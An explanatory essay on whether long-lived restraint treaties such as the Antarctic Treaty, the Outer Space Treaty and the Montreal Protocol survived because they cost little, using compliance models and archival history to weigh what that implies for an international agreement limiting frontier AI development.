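# Did long-lived international restraint agreements last because they cost little, and what follows for frontier AI?

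## What exactly is being claimed?

A restraint regime is an international agreement, together with the institutions and practices around it, under which states refrain from an activity they could carry out. Several have lasted for decades, including the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. People who want limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones) cite such agreements as evidence that states can refrain from a dangerous activity for a long time.

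A common reply is that these agreements were cheap. In its strongest form it has three parts:

- **A historical finding.** The parties to the durable agreements gave up little by joining them.
- **A causal explanation.** The agreements lasted because the parties gave up little.
- **An inference to AI.** Restraint on frontier AI would require states to give up a great deal, so the survival of the cheap agreements is weak evidence that AI restraint would survive.

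The conclusion is only that the survival of past agreements is weak evidence that an AI agreement would last, not that one would collapse. Someone could accept all three parts of the claim and still expect an AI agreement to last for reasons specific to it.

### The three agreements

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, and it took effect on 23 June 1961. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, on its *Parties* page, counts 46 accessions since then, for a total of 58 parties. *The Antarctic Treaty*, as the United Nations published it in 1961, forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests south of 60 degrees South, along with nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. It also leaves existing territorial claims as they were and bars states from making new claims or enlarging old ones. A 1991 protocol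 added a ban on mining. Thirty years after the treaty took effect, any party with a vote in its regular meetings may call a review conference. If an amendment approved there fails to take effect within two years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. No party could have left by this route before the middle of 1995.

The Outer Space Treaty dates from 27 January 1967 and took effect that October. Wikipedia's article *Outer Space Treaty* lists 118 parties. They agree not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or station them elsewhere in space, and not to build military bases, test weapons or hold military manoeuvres on the Moon or other celestial bodies. No state may claim territory there. A party can leave on one year's notice without giving a reason.

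Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, under a framework convention agreed in Vienna two years earlier. The protocol sets timetables for ending the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Developing countries get extra time and financial help (Wikipedia, *Montreal Protocol*). The Vienna convention has 198 parties, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a survey of how comparable treaties end, and the protocol has the same near-universal membership. Under *Article 19* of the protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme, a party may leave on one year's notice once it has been bound by the main obligations for four years.

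### How the treaties enter the AI debate

Verity Harding, a DeepMind researcher and Cambridge fellow, was an early advocate of using the Outer Space Treaty as a roadmap for cooperation on AI. Quartz reported her argument along with a reservation from Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation that rockets were rare in the 1960s, whereas businesses already use algorithms everywhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) offers the Montreal Protocol as a model, but with conditions, including identifiable alternative technologies and economic arrangements that deal with who bears the cost. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars also draw on various arms control agreements and on bodies as different as the civil aviation authority ICAO and the physics laboratory CERN.

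In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, cites the Montreal Protocol and several arms control treaties, then raises the cost objection himself. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time of the protocol, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. He uses the precedents only to show that proposals of this general kind are not absurd, and the cost objection does little to weaken that claim. It is a stronger objection to using them as evidence that an AI agreement would probably last.

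Others object more strongly. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight dimensions, including strategic value, and finds conditions less favourable to restraint for AI on all of them. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, argues that a freeze on AI requires each state to give up an advantage now, trusting that its rivals are doing the same. He thinks the freeze would fail as soon as one state suspected another of cheating.

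### Four things that "value" can mean

These writers are not all talking about the same quantity. An invented example helps to keep the candidates apart.

Suppose two states share an inland sea, and the gas under each state's half is worth $100 billion after extraction costs. This is the *gross value* of the restricted activity, before subtracting substitutes and whatever the state would have given up anyway. In each state, local opposition would have kept $40 billion of the gas in the ground even without an agreement. If the two states agree not to drill, each can get $45 billion of the same benefit from wind power and imports. By complying, each state gives up 100 − 40 − 45 = $15 billion. This is the *forgone value*, the loss compared with what the state would have done without the agreement.

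Drilling also pollutes the fishery. Each state's drilling does $12 billion of damage to itself and another $12 billion to its neighbour, so if both abstain, each avoids $24 billion of damage. This *harm avoided by joint restraint* exceeds the forgone value by $9 billion, so each state is $9 billion better off under the agreement than if both drilled.

If one state drills in secret while the other abstains, it recovers its $15 billion, has the regional gas market to itself (worth, say, another $40 billion) and suffers $12 billion of damage from its own pollution. Its *gain from defection* is 15 + 40 − 12 = $43 billion.

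| Quantity, per state | With wind power and imports | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Forgone value | $15 billion | $60 billion |
| Gain from defection | $43 billion | $88 billion |
| Harm avoided by joint restraint | $24 billion | $24 billion |

The right-hand column shows the same case without substitutes. The gas is worth the same as before, but each state now gives up $60 billion to avoid $24 billion of harm, so no agreement is worth having any longer. Gross value alone is therefore a very poor guide to whether restraint is affordable.

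The gain from defection can also change while the other three stay the same. If inspectors find the drilling early and the neighbour starts drilling too, the cheating state loses its export monopoly and suffers the second lot of pollution. It then ends up close to where mutual drilling would have left it, which is $9 billion worse off than under the agreement. So an agreement can cost little to keep and still be tempting to break, or cost a lot and not be tempting to break, depending on how long a cheating state can expect the others to keep complying.

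Scher's figures are closest to gross value, and they are not quite comparable, because a market is normally measured by a year's sales, whereas a share price reflects expected profits over many years. Their raw ratio is 400 to 1, but Scher put the difference at roughly one and a half orders of magnitude, or about thirtyfold, with wide error bars. Neither the market figure nor the share-price figure measures what anyone gave up or would give up, since CFC makers could sell other chemicals and Scher's proposed treaty would leave many existing AI systems running.

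In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) describes a plausible "tremendous" advantage for whoever breaks an agreement and builds a superintelligence that is at least roughly aligned with human values. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that defecting would instead bring a loss. A superintelligence built with anything like present understanding would, it says, kill its makers along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would have nothing to gain by cheating. In the gas example, this is like raising a state's damage from its own drilling above $55 billion, which makes drilling alone unprofitable. The site concedes that a government might still cheat if it believed it had a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of causing everyone's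 death. A government's behaviour therefore depends on how much it believes it would gain, and governments may disagree very widely about that.

### What counts as lasting

"Lasting" can mean that a treaty stays in force and keeps its members (formal survival), that its parties do what it requires (compliance), or that they still behave differently because of it (continued effect on behaviour).

Formal survival is the easiest kind of durability to observe and the least informative. Finke reports that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and that no state has ever withdrawn. Yet Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation. The Paris Agreement on climate change obliged its 194 parties to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but only 57 had done so by that September.

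How much we can infer from a treaty's survival depends partly on its exit rules. Any party could leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving written notice and waiting a year, so continued membership suggests that its members prefer to stay. That could be because restraint costs them little or because it benefits them a lot. The Antarctic Treaty's survival up to the mid-1990s is weaker evidence, since no withdrawal by notice could lawfully have taken effect before then.

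Compliance is harder to establish. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty inspect each other, and they carried out more than 50 inspections between 1961 and 2015, according to the *Antarctic Treaty* page of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. But good compliance doesn't show that an agreement changed anything. If no government wants a military base on the Moon, every government will obey the ban on building one.

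People who raise the cost objection accept that the agreements formally survived and, for the most part, that the parties complied. A durable agreement here means one that stays in force while its main parties broadly keep to it. Effect on behaviour is more contentious and is easy to confuse with cost. In the gas example, with substitutes available, the agreement keeps in the ground $60 billion worth of gas that each state would otherwise have extracted, at a cost of $15 billion. Political scientists call the effect on behaviour *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deep agreement can be cheap if there are good substitutes, so proof that a treaty changed behaviour a great deal does not by itself prove that it was expensive.

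### What would refute each part

The historical finding is that the parties to these treaties gave up little of value, so it fails for any treaty under which an important party gave up a lot. Good evidence against it would be plans, budgets or assessments from the period showing that a government meant to do the forbidden thing and had no adequate substitute. A government may also sign believing that it is giving up a lot and learn ten years later that it gave up little. The finding would then be true in retrospect, but the government would still have accepted what it saw as a large sacrifice, which is the kind of precedent people who hope for AI restraint need. The finding could also hold for one treaty and fail for another, in which case the second would again count as a precedent.

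The claim that agreements lasted because they cost little fails if agreements that cost a lot last about as well. An agreement that outlived a steep rise in its own cost would also count against the claim, as would evidence that something else held the parties together, such as inspections or side payments (money, technology or other benefits given to a party to make complying worthwhile). Such evidence is hard to find because states choose which treaties to sign and may sign mainly those they expect to keep easily.

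If every long-lived agreement cost its members little, none of them tested whether a costly one could last. As long as cost plausibly affects survival, they are therefore a poor guide to costly restraint on AI, even if low cost isn't why they lasted. Only the stronger conclusion, that costly AI restraint would probably break down, requires that low cost made the agreements last.

The inference fails if AI restraint would cost its parties little, or if some feature other than cost makes the old cases a good guide. Not all advocates of a halt claim that it would cost little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that their draft would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti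 (2026) argues instead from the harm, saying that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government.

Much of this depends on the choice of *reference class*, the set of past cases used to judge how a new case is likely to turn out. The three treaties make a poor one. People cite them because they lasted, so we can't tell from their survival how often restraint works. Finke looks at a wider set with a more mixed record. It includes the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited existing and future missile defences, passing up a possible military advantage. The United States withdrew in 2002. The set also includes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. Several parties broke it in letter or in spirit before Japan gave notice to end it.

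One could also sort the cases by how safely compliance can be inspected, rather than by cost. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. On their account, treaties work best for weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and are not integrated into the rest of the economy. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore predicts that arms control for AI in general will fail, but it counts a ban on developing superintelligence among the more promising cases, partly because the benefit would be so large that states would tolerate some exposure. That prediction assumes inspectors could tell superintelligence work from ordinary AI work. Scher, whose proposed treaty would restrict AI research as well as large training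 runs, conceded that the research ban looks hard to verify and called this one of the plan's weak points.

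## Why would a costly agreement be harder to keep than a cheap one?

The claim that some agreements last because they are cheap needs a mechanism, and it isn't obvious that one exists. Governments keep many promises that have become inconvenient, usually without anyone threatening them. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) bases its account of treaties on that observation, and in that account the cost of a promise matters much less than the claim requires.

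One account of treaty compliance starts from the assumption that states generally tend to keep their treaties, and supports it with three reasons. Reopening a settled policy takes up officials' time, so a bureaucracy follows the rule unless something important has changed. No state has to sign a treaty against its interests, and long negotiations adjust the text until the main parties can accept it. Officials also tend to think that the law binds them.

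On this view, few lapses are deliberate cheating. The text may be ambiguous, a government may lack the staff or money to do what it promised, or the changes may take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half the members had fully reported their CFC consumption, and most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help to report it. The remedies are better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial aid, and openness about what each party is doing. Sanctions play only a small part because they are costly, hard to organise and may not work.

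Critics named this the managerial school because it treats non-compliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. If the school is right, low cost may not be why the old agreements lasted, and a costly one could last about as well with clear wording and competent administration.

The evidence that states generally comply with agreements is weaker than it sounds. Chayes and Chayes themselves hold that nobody can measure the general rate. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but left its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia alone, and there is no sensible way to turn that record into a compliance rate. Simmons (1998) likewise argues in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of the field, that a rate needs a denominator and that it is far from clear what this would be. The propensity to comply is a working assumption that most practitioners share, and even the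 main critics of Chayes and Chayes were willing to grant it.

### The school orchestra

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and enforcement is rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to show that cutting the music budget did no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that can't rehearse will choose easier music, so counting mistakes can't show what the cuts did unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

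States rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to break, so the treaties we can observe are mostly ones that the parties expected to keep. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the observed cases aren't a random sample. A high compliance rate could mean that states will keep any agreement without enforcement, or that they sign only agreements that need little enforcement, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

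Three years earlier, Chayes and Chayes had also observed that important parties may refuse strict rules when compliance looks doubtful, and that the result may be a looser agreement. They thought this was often a good way to begin, but Downs and colleagues think this pattern undermines any inference from easy treaties to hard ones.

They account for difficulty by measuring a treaty's depth of cooperation. Ideally, depth would be the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that the treaty captures. Since nobody knows what a perfect treaty would achieve, they instead measure how far the treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. An analyst can estimate that baseline from the situation at signing or by extending the trend of earlier years. They admit that both estimates are crude.

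Their argument that deep agreements need enforcement rests on a model of two states that tax each other's goods. Without an agreement, each sets a tariff of 100 percent. Both would gain from lower tariffs, but each could temporarily gain even more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. The only penalty for cheating is that the other state returns to high tariffs for some number of periods. The states discount the future at about 5 percent a period, so a benefit of 1 next period is worth 0.95 now (a *discount factor* of 0.95).

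As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. A 5 percent cut needs only two periods of punishment, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent, although both states would benefit from a deeper one. These figures depend on one set of assumed payoffs and are not estimates of real trade policy, but the general pattern carries over. The punishment must take away at least as much as the cheating state gained, whether or not that is proportionate to the harm done to the other state.

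### Does the record fit?

If enforcement didn't matter, we should find many deep agreements without it. Downs and colleagues reviewed American arms control agreements since 1945 and found few. The first US–Soviet agreement to limit offensive nuclear missiles, SALT I, froze land-based launchers at the number each side had or was building, and let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed a 40 percent rise in land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The total number of weapons, including bombers' cruise missiles, could grow by 50 to 70 percent. These increases were close to what both sides already planned to build.

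Trade is their best case for enforcement, because its institutions became more demanding over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions once in its history. The World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, required much deeper cuts in trade barriers. Its rulings take effect unless every member votes to reject them, and if the loser neither complies nor compensates, the winner automatically gets permission to retaliate. Stricter rules and stronger enforcement arrived together, as the tariff model predicts, but because one negotiation produced both, the case can't show that the rules would have failed without the enforcement.

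Environmental treaties seem to fit this pattern too. According to Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, the few studies of the question suggest that the cuts countries agreed on sulphur and greenhouse gases were close to what they would have made out of self-interest. Finus concludes the same about the Montreal Protocol, where the dispute is largely about when cheap substitutes became available. He also rates compliance lower than either side in the original debate did. The convention on trade in endangered species alone has more than 300 infractions a year.

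Three treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep arms cuts with little provision for enforcement. START cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, INF eliminated a whole class of missiles, and a third treaty greatly reduced conventional forces in Europe. Downs and colleagues concede that such deep agreements clearly exist. But they add that these treaties may have required less change than it appears, because they are compared with the behaviour of a Soviet political system that was disappearing. That argument is reasonable for START but less convincing for INF, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The record therefore supports a tendency for demanding agreements to be harder to keep, but the exceptions include some of the most important arms treaties ever made.

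### The arithmetic of keeping a promise

A general version of the tariff argument shows which quantities matter. Suppose two states keep an agreement period after period. If one of them cheats, it gains an extra G in that period. The other then stops cooperating for good, and from the next period on the cheating state is worse off by L per period than if the agreement had survived. Let δ be the discount factor. The future losses are worth

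Lδ + Lδ² + Lδ³ + … = Lδ/(1 − δ)

in today's terms. Cheating doesn't pay if G is no larger than this sum, and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ G/(G + L).

FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published an equivalent formula in a study of environmental agreements. With G = 1 and L = 3, the agreement holds if δ is at least 0.25, so a government would cheat only if it discounted the future at more than 300 percent per period. With G = 20 and L = 3, δ must be at least 20/23, or about 0.87, so a government would cheat at any discount rate above 15 percent per period.

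This condition is harder to satisfy than it may sound, because δ also has to cover the chance that the future loss never arrives. The government may fall, the technology may become obsolete or the treaty may collapse for some other reason. If a government has a 5 percent discount rate and sees a 10 percent chance of such an event each period, its effective δ is about 0.86, so it would keep the first agreement but break the other.

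Only the ratio of G to L matters here. An agreement that costs ten times as much is no harder to keep if the loss from its collapse is also ten times as large. Higher cost still tends to make an agreement harder to keep, as the example of the two states with the gas field shows when its figures are treated as yearly amounts. With a forgone value of $15 billion, G is the $43 billion gain from defection, and L is the $9 billion by which the agreement is better than both states drilling. The table varies the forgone value and holds everything else fixed.

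| Forgone value per year | G | L | Smallest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $33 billion | $19 billion | 0.63 |
| $15 billion | $43 billion | $9 billion | 0.83 |
| $20 billion | $48 billion | $4 billion | 0.92 |
| $24 billion | $52 billion | $0 | 1.00 |

Each extra billion of value that a state forgoes under an agreement adds a billion to what it gains by cheating and takes a billion off what it loses if the agreement ends. The cost objection relies on this mechanism, which works only if the benefits of restraint stay the same as the cost rises. Someone who thinks the most valuable activities are also the most dangerous can therefore accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion that costlier agreements are harder to keep.

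### Slow detection and permanent victories

So far, we have assumed that a cheating state gains for one period before the other side responds. Suppose instead that the other side takes k periods to detect the cheating and respond, and the cheating state gains G in each of them. The agreement then holds if δᵏ ≥ G/(G + L). With δ = 0.95 and L = 3, an agreement with G = 1 survives a delay of up to 27 periods, while one with G = 20 survives a delay of two periods but not three. Poor inspection is therefore much more likely to break a costly agreement than a cheap one.

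Much of the academic work on international institutions since the mid-1980s starts from this point. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai writes that, in this work, institutions help states cooperate by supplying information about who is complying, so that states can respond in kind. Downs and colleagues object that information achieves little unless someone acts on it. They borrow the title of Fred Iklé's 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", and note that American officials knew of or suspected some breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty and did little about them.

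Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Inspectors could hardly check this, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance came close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that port officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Both are probably right, and the case bears on the cost objection because shipowners obeyed an expensive rule once cheating was visible and promptly cost them money. But the shipowners were private firms facing port authorities with power over their ships,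 and nobody has that kind of power over a major state.

This argument assumes that the injured party can still retaliate after it discovers the cheating. If one successful act of cheating wins the contest for good, the winner loses nothing later. L is then zero, G/(G + L) equals 1, and no government that discounts the future at all is patient enough to comply.

Deterrence then has to come from the chance of failing. Suppose a state that wins gains 20 in every period from now on. At δ = 0.95 this is worth 400 today. If the others catch it first, it gains nothing and loses 3 in every later period, which is worth 57. Cheating doesn't pay if its chance of winning is below 57/457, or about 12 percent. Raising δ to 0.99 moves that threshold only to about 13 percent, because a patient government cares more about the permanent prize as well as the permanent penalty. So patience, which does most of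 the work in the ordinary case, does almost nothing here, and the agreement depends on stopping a breach before it succeeds. (A prize that might also destroy the winner, as some people expect of superintelligence, would be worth less than 400 and perhaps less than nothing.)

### Why numbers matter

Agreements among more than two parties face a further problem that patience can't solve, because retaliation also hurts the states that carry it out. If one country leaves a pollution treaty and all the others start polluting again in response, they lose the treaty's benefits too, so they would all prefer to forgive the offender and keep the treaty. A government that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat of retaliation.

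The economist Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied which agreements can survive if every party must want to keep them and the punishing countries must prefer punishing to starting afresh. He found that when many countries share the resource, such agreements achieve little more than no cooperation would. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reaches the same result with very simple mathematics. In one version, each of N identical countries decides whether to make an effort that costs it c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit b. If all of them make the effort, each gains bN − c.

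Suppose one country cheats and then wants to return. The others can demand that it first make the effort alone, and each of them receives b while it does. If they waive this demand, each receives bN − c. The demand is credible only if b is at least bN − c, which means that N can be at most 1 + c/b.

With b = 1 and c = 149, up to 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but it is worth only 1 to each of them. With b = 3 and c = 4, full cooperation among 150 countries would be worth 446 to each, but no more than two countries can sustain it. To punish one cheat among the 150 in the second case, each of the other countries would have to accept 3 instead of 446. Wide agreements are stable mainly where they aren't much needed, which is sometimes called the paradox of cooperation. Finus, Furini and Rohrer give a full analytical proof in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, thirty years after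 the original paper.

Partial cooperation is possible, but it may achieve little. In a ten-country example from the same FAO study, the countries' total benefit is 38,000 without a treaty and would be 200,000 if all ten cooperated. The treaty is stable with three members, which raises the total to 57,200. Each member then gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. Outsiders don't join because an outsider that did would get only 5,600.

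This led Barrett to think that both sides of the compliance debate had missed the main constraint. He accepted the managerial school's assumption and modeled states as always keeping the treaties they join. In that model, still only a few countries join when the gains are large, because no norm of international law obliges a state to sign anything. A threat strong enough to stop members from leaving is also strong enough to stop them from cheating, so the harder task is getting countries to join and stay.

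Barrett's result differs from the cost objection, though the two are often confused. In his model, a higher cost c, with the benefits fixed, makes punishment more credible because the punishing countries have less to lose. The two-party condition implies the opposite, that a higher cost makes cooperation harder to sustain. With b = 1 and c = 149, a country in a group of 150 gains 148 by cheating and loses 1 per period if cooperation ends, so it would need a discount factor above 0.99 to keep cooperating. Barrett avoids this problem by assuming that countries are extremely patient. His theory implies that broad agreements last when they achieve little more than states would achieve separately. That can happen because compliance costs nearly as much as it is worth, or because each state would have acted alone anyway. The agreement is cheap only in the second case.

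Small groups do much better. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* observes that agreements among a few neighbours tend to carry harsher penalties than worldwide ones. A pact between Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan to control desert locusts lapses if membership falls below three, unless the remaining two choose to continue. The threat is believable because a country has little reason to fight locusts if its neighbours don't. The fur seal treaty among four powers had a similar clause. By contrast, the plant protection convention that 81 countries signed requires little more than a national office that can issue certificates and regulate plant imports.

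These models assume that countries are identical, though great powers and small states are not, and that countries can punish each other only by withdrawing the cooperation in question. Barrett notes that threats to restrict trade can support cooperation that would otherwise fail, as the Montreal Protocol's trade measures did. Different assumptions about membership can also change which agreements last. In Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long's model (*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, 2021), members cooperate only partially, and an agreement that starts small can grow large. The trade-off in their model is between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. If that is closer to the truth, shallowness is a poor explanation of why any treaty survived.

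### The managerial school's best answer

The arithmetic treats G and L as given, but Chayes and Chayes, of the managerial school, argue that a treaty changes what states lose by doing what it forbids. Without a treaty limiting missile defences, a Soviet defence system would have brought some suitable American military or political response. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 treaty would have brought broad hostility and put cooperation on other matters at risk for years. L therefore includes damage to dealings unrelated to the treaty. Simmons finds a related idea among scholars who explain compliance by reputation, since a state known for breaking agreements will suffer for it later. Nobody has a good estimate of these losses. They would have to be very large to offset a decisive military advantage, and they would do little to deter a state that expected to need no partners afterwards.

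Chayes and Chayes also deny that one serious breach must end an agreement. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the missile defence treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. The United States complained for years and tied progress on other arms agreements to the issue, but never seriously pursued withdrawal. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. This case is a real problem for any theory in which cooperation ends at the first violation. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the stakes are high because, as Chayes and Chayes say, the radar didn't threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences. They expect parties to demand stricter compliance where security is at stake.

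Free riding may also spread less than the models predict. A group of states that benefits on net from its own restraint will continue even if others defect. Chayes and Chayes think treaties can usually survive a good deal of defection, up to a tipping point where too many defections, or one by a major power, could bring the agreement down. Their view is close to Barrett's, in which small groups of states can be stable, but they are more optimistic about how large the group can be.

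The most important part of their answer is that governments can begin with an undemanding agreement and tighten it as they learn more and come to trust the arrangements. The ozone convention of 1985 required only cooperation on research and policy, so anyone judging by that agreement alone would have thought it demanded almost nothing. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in CFCs, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out completely. They also argue that negotiation changes what governments want, because it makes officials think about longer-term interests and gives some of them a personal stake in the outcome.

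Downs and colleagues accept part of this. They write that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But they object that policymakers know something about penalties and don't know how to produce such changes on purpose. Even so, governments often choose weak penalties. According to Simmons, Downs and Rocke argued in earlier work that states kept GATT enforcement mild because each expected that domestic pressure might one day force it to break the rules. A government that doubts its own future compliance has a reason to resist the enforcement that a costly agreement needs, and that doubt is likely to be greatest where complying means giving up a lot.

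## What did states give up under the Antarctic Treaty?

There is good evidence of what the United States privately thought it was giving up in Antarctica. The Eisenhower administration discussed the continent repeatedly between 1953 and 1959. *The return of Antarctica and the origins and future of potential conflict* (2014), a study of those meetings, suggests that because the matter never seemed urgent, officials may have spoken frankly and the government later released the key papers. Evidence about Soviet thinking is thinner, so the account of it here relies mostly on Soviet actions and American reports of them.

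### How the treaty works

The treaty bans military activity but lets armed forces support science and other peaceful work, so the US Navy could go on supplying American stations. It also bans nuclear explosions. However, under the text published by the United Nations, if all the states with a vote in the treaty's meetings join a later agreement on such explosions, that agreement's rules apply in Antarctica.

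Seven states had claimed territory in Antarctica by 1959: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The treaty froze these claims and provides that nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken them. A country could run a station for sixty years without improving its claim, so states have much less reason to race to build stations.

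Any party with a vote may appoint observers, who can enter any station at any time, board ships and aircraft that are unloading, and take photographs from the air. Governments must also announce their expeditions and stations in advance. The Soviet Union accepted these terms while refusing on-site inspection almost everywhere else, which suggests it had little to hide in Antarctica.

### What Washington thought it was worth

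In January 1956, Eisenhower asked the head of the National Science Foundation what the United States would get for the expense of backing up territorial claims (National Security Council minutes, 1956). He was told that the weather data would be very valuable but that nobody knew much about the economic resources. Eisenhower wanted to know what use the claims would be before taking on the expense, and he suspected that even if minerals turned up, the cost of extracting them would make their value doubtful.

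Newspapers were more excited about Antarctica's resources. That same month, a New Zealand report, now in the archive Papers Past, said the continent's vast potential wealth in minerals and oil had been confirmed, and it predicted a "land grab". Privately, however, officials saw little immediate value there. A draft policy sent to the National Security Council's planners (Boggs, 1957, *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*) said Antarctica had "little or no present economic value" and only remote strategic significance, but added that new knowledge or technology might change this greatly.

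The same draft nevertheless assumed that the United States would make a claim, with a target date of 1 January 1959. In June 1957 the National Security Council (1957) adopted a policy of announcing a full claim once the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran to the end of 1958, was no longer an obstacle. The treaty therefore stopped the United States from making a claim it had planned. But hardly anyone at the June meeting wanted to pay for the plan. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw no need for further scientific spending to support a claim, the defence secretary complained about the expense, and the budget director thought it a very bad time to stake out territory. The treaty also let the United States keep whatever basis for a claim it already had.

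The US armed forces objected most. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records Admiral Arleigh Burke saying in January that the Navy was spending a great deal at McMurdo, in territory New Zealand claimed, and might be "building a house on someone else's lot". Two months later the Joint Chiefs opposed the policy that led to the treaty. They wanted the United States to make a claim as soon as possible and the Soviet Union to have no say in running the continent.

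When Eisenhower worried about a Soviet base in Antarctica, Burke doubted that bases there were practicable at all, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958). This was his chance to argue for American bases if he thought them valuable. Dulles said everyone agreed that military use was unlikely in the immediate future, but he was thinking about what might happen over the next twenty years or more. He compared Antarctica with Alaska, which nobody had thought much of when the United States bought it.

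So the United States gave up a military option that had little value at the time, and the Soviet Union gave up the same option in return. Dulles valued the Soviet concession because he saw no way to remove the Soviets from Antarctica without force. Donald Quarles, the acting defence secretary, worried about the burden of enforcing an agreement, which he expected to fall largely on the United States.

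The United States had once cared more about Antarctica. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) describes a 1939 State Department report that listed minerals, air routes and military interest among the reasons for making claims. After the Second World War, the US Navy sent its largest Antarctic expedition to train in the cold and strengthen a possible claim. The treaty forbids military manoeuvres, but the Navy could still train in the Arctic, where it was much more likely to fight.

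### What the others had at stake

The states with territorial claims had more to lose, at least in pride. American officials expected Chile and Argentina to be the hardest to persuade, because both resented the British claim. In 1952 Argentine personnel had fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula. Australia and New Zealand worried more about the Soviet Union, which had built stations in the sector Australia claimed and seemed intent on staying.

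The claimants gave up the formal power to exclude others from land they considered their own, but they couldn't have excluded a superpower anyway. Boggs conceded in his draft that even an American claim might not make the Soviets leave, and might provoke them to make a claim of their own. The claimants therefore gave up little compared with what would have happened without a treaty. They also escaped a contest that was costing them money and could have turned violent.

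The Soviet Union gave up the chance to use its stations to claim territory. Its historical case rested on a single voyage of 1819–21, but its recent activity gave it a basis for claims that the Western powers might have found hard to refute. It kept its stations and got an equal voice in the treaty's meetings. American officials feared that it might build a base, but reported no plan for one.

India had raised the possibility of nuclear tests in Antarctica. All three nuclear powers already had test sites elsewhere and had suspended testing a year before the treaty was signed, so they gave up almost nothing by accepting the treaty's ban on nuclear tests. The southern countries closest to any fallout gained a good deal. Governments made a similar bargain over the Moon eight years later.

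### The harder case of minerals

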